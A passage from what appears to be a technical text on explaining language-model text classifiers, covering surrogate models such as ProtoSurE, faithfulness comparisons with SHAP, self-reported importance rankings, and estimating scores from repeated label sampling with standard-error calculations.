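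ProtoSurE needs the language model's labels but no ground-truth labels. Across four models and four datasets, it gave the same label as the language model for 89.6% of the texts on average. On hotel reviews labelled by Llama-3.1 8B, the agreement was 96.5% with 128 training texts and 98.4% with 1,024, so a few hundred calls to the language model may be enough for an entire collection.

Agreement on labels is weak evidence that the surrogate works the way the model does. Two sentiment classifiers that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of texts, even if they use different evidence. A better test would use the texts that the language model labels wrongly. The surrogate also gives a different label from the model for about one text in ten on average, and its explanations for those texts support a label the model didn't give.

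ProtoSurE did better than SHAP and several gradient-based methods on most measures of faithfulness, but some of these comparisons mean little for GPT-4o mini. Comprehensiveness was 0.005 for ProtoSurE, 0.004 for the model's own explanations and −0.020 for SHAP, so removing the sentences that any of these three methods ranked highest barely changed the model's score.

The standard version also uses word scores from inside the language model. These raised agreement by less than one percentage point, so a user of a closed model loses little by leaving them out. A more important limitation is that the surrogate scores each sentence separately and adds up the results. In a review that says "The room was spotless. Nothing else was," it can't account for how the meaning of the second sentence depends on the first.

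### Asking the model for its reasons

Users of a language model can ask it which parts of the text mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked two models to rank numbered sentences and phrases by their importance to a summary, then compared these rankings with MExGen's in a deletion test. DeepSeek-V3's own rankings had areas of 10.5 and 13.5 on the two news datasets, compared with 12.7 and 14.1 for C-LIME. Those of the smaller Granite 3.3 had areas of 9.5 and 7.1, compared with 18.9 and 17.3 for C-LIME with access to probabilities. Asking takes one extra call, so it may be a useful way to find candidates to test by deletion.

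*LAMP* (2026) describes a surrogate whose features are the model's stated reasons instead of the words in the text. It fits a linear model that links the weights of these reasons to the prediction. The surrogate can show whether changing a stated reason changes the answer, but not which words in the text led to that reason.

### When the service returns only a label

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, a program can estimate a variant's score by requesting its label several times. If the model writes "urgent" in seven of ten replies, the estimate is 0.7. This works only if the model's output is partly random. The temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, also affects the score. For a one-token label, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds, which lowers a score of 0.98 to 0.88. The program should therefore use the same temperature as the deployed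 classifier.

Repeated sampling can be better even when probabilities are available. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final label may be close to 1 because the reasoning has already determined the answer. Only repeated runs show how often the reasoning leads to each label.

With m labels per variant, the estimated score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true probability. For p = 0.5, this is 0.5 with one label and 0.16 with ten. Adding this noise to the earlier estimate for LIME's weights gives a standard error of about

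√[(r² + p(1 − p)/m) · 8/n]

where n is the number of variants and r is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. The table shows the result for 1,000 calls, with r = 0.2 and p near 0.5.

| Use of the 1,000 calls | Standard error of a weight |
|---|---|
| Probabilities for 1,000 variants | 0.018 |
| One label for each of 1,000 variants | 0.048 |
| Ten labels for each of 100 variants | 0.072 |

For a fixed number of calls, querying new variants works better than repeating old ones, because each new variant reduces both kinds of error. Matching the precision that probabilities give would still take about seven times as many calls.

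Single labels also make local fidelity look worse than it is. If the true probabilities average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.22, a surrogate that predicts every probability exactly has an R² of only about 0.2 against single labels. Labeling each of a few dozen variants many times gives a fairer estimate.

Sampling reveals little about a label's probability when the model is nearly certain. If the probability is 0.95, ten requests all return that label about 60% of the time, and if it is 0.999, they almost always do, so ten matching labels don't distinguish the two cases. If the service always returns the same label for the same text, repeating the request adds no information. The surrogate then has only zeros and ones to fit, and a deletion that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.60 appears to have no effect.
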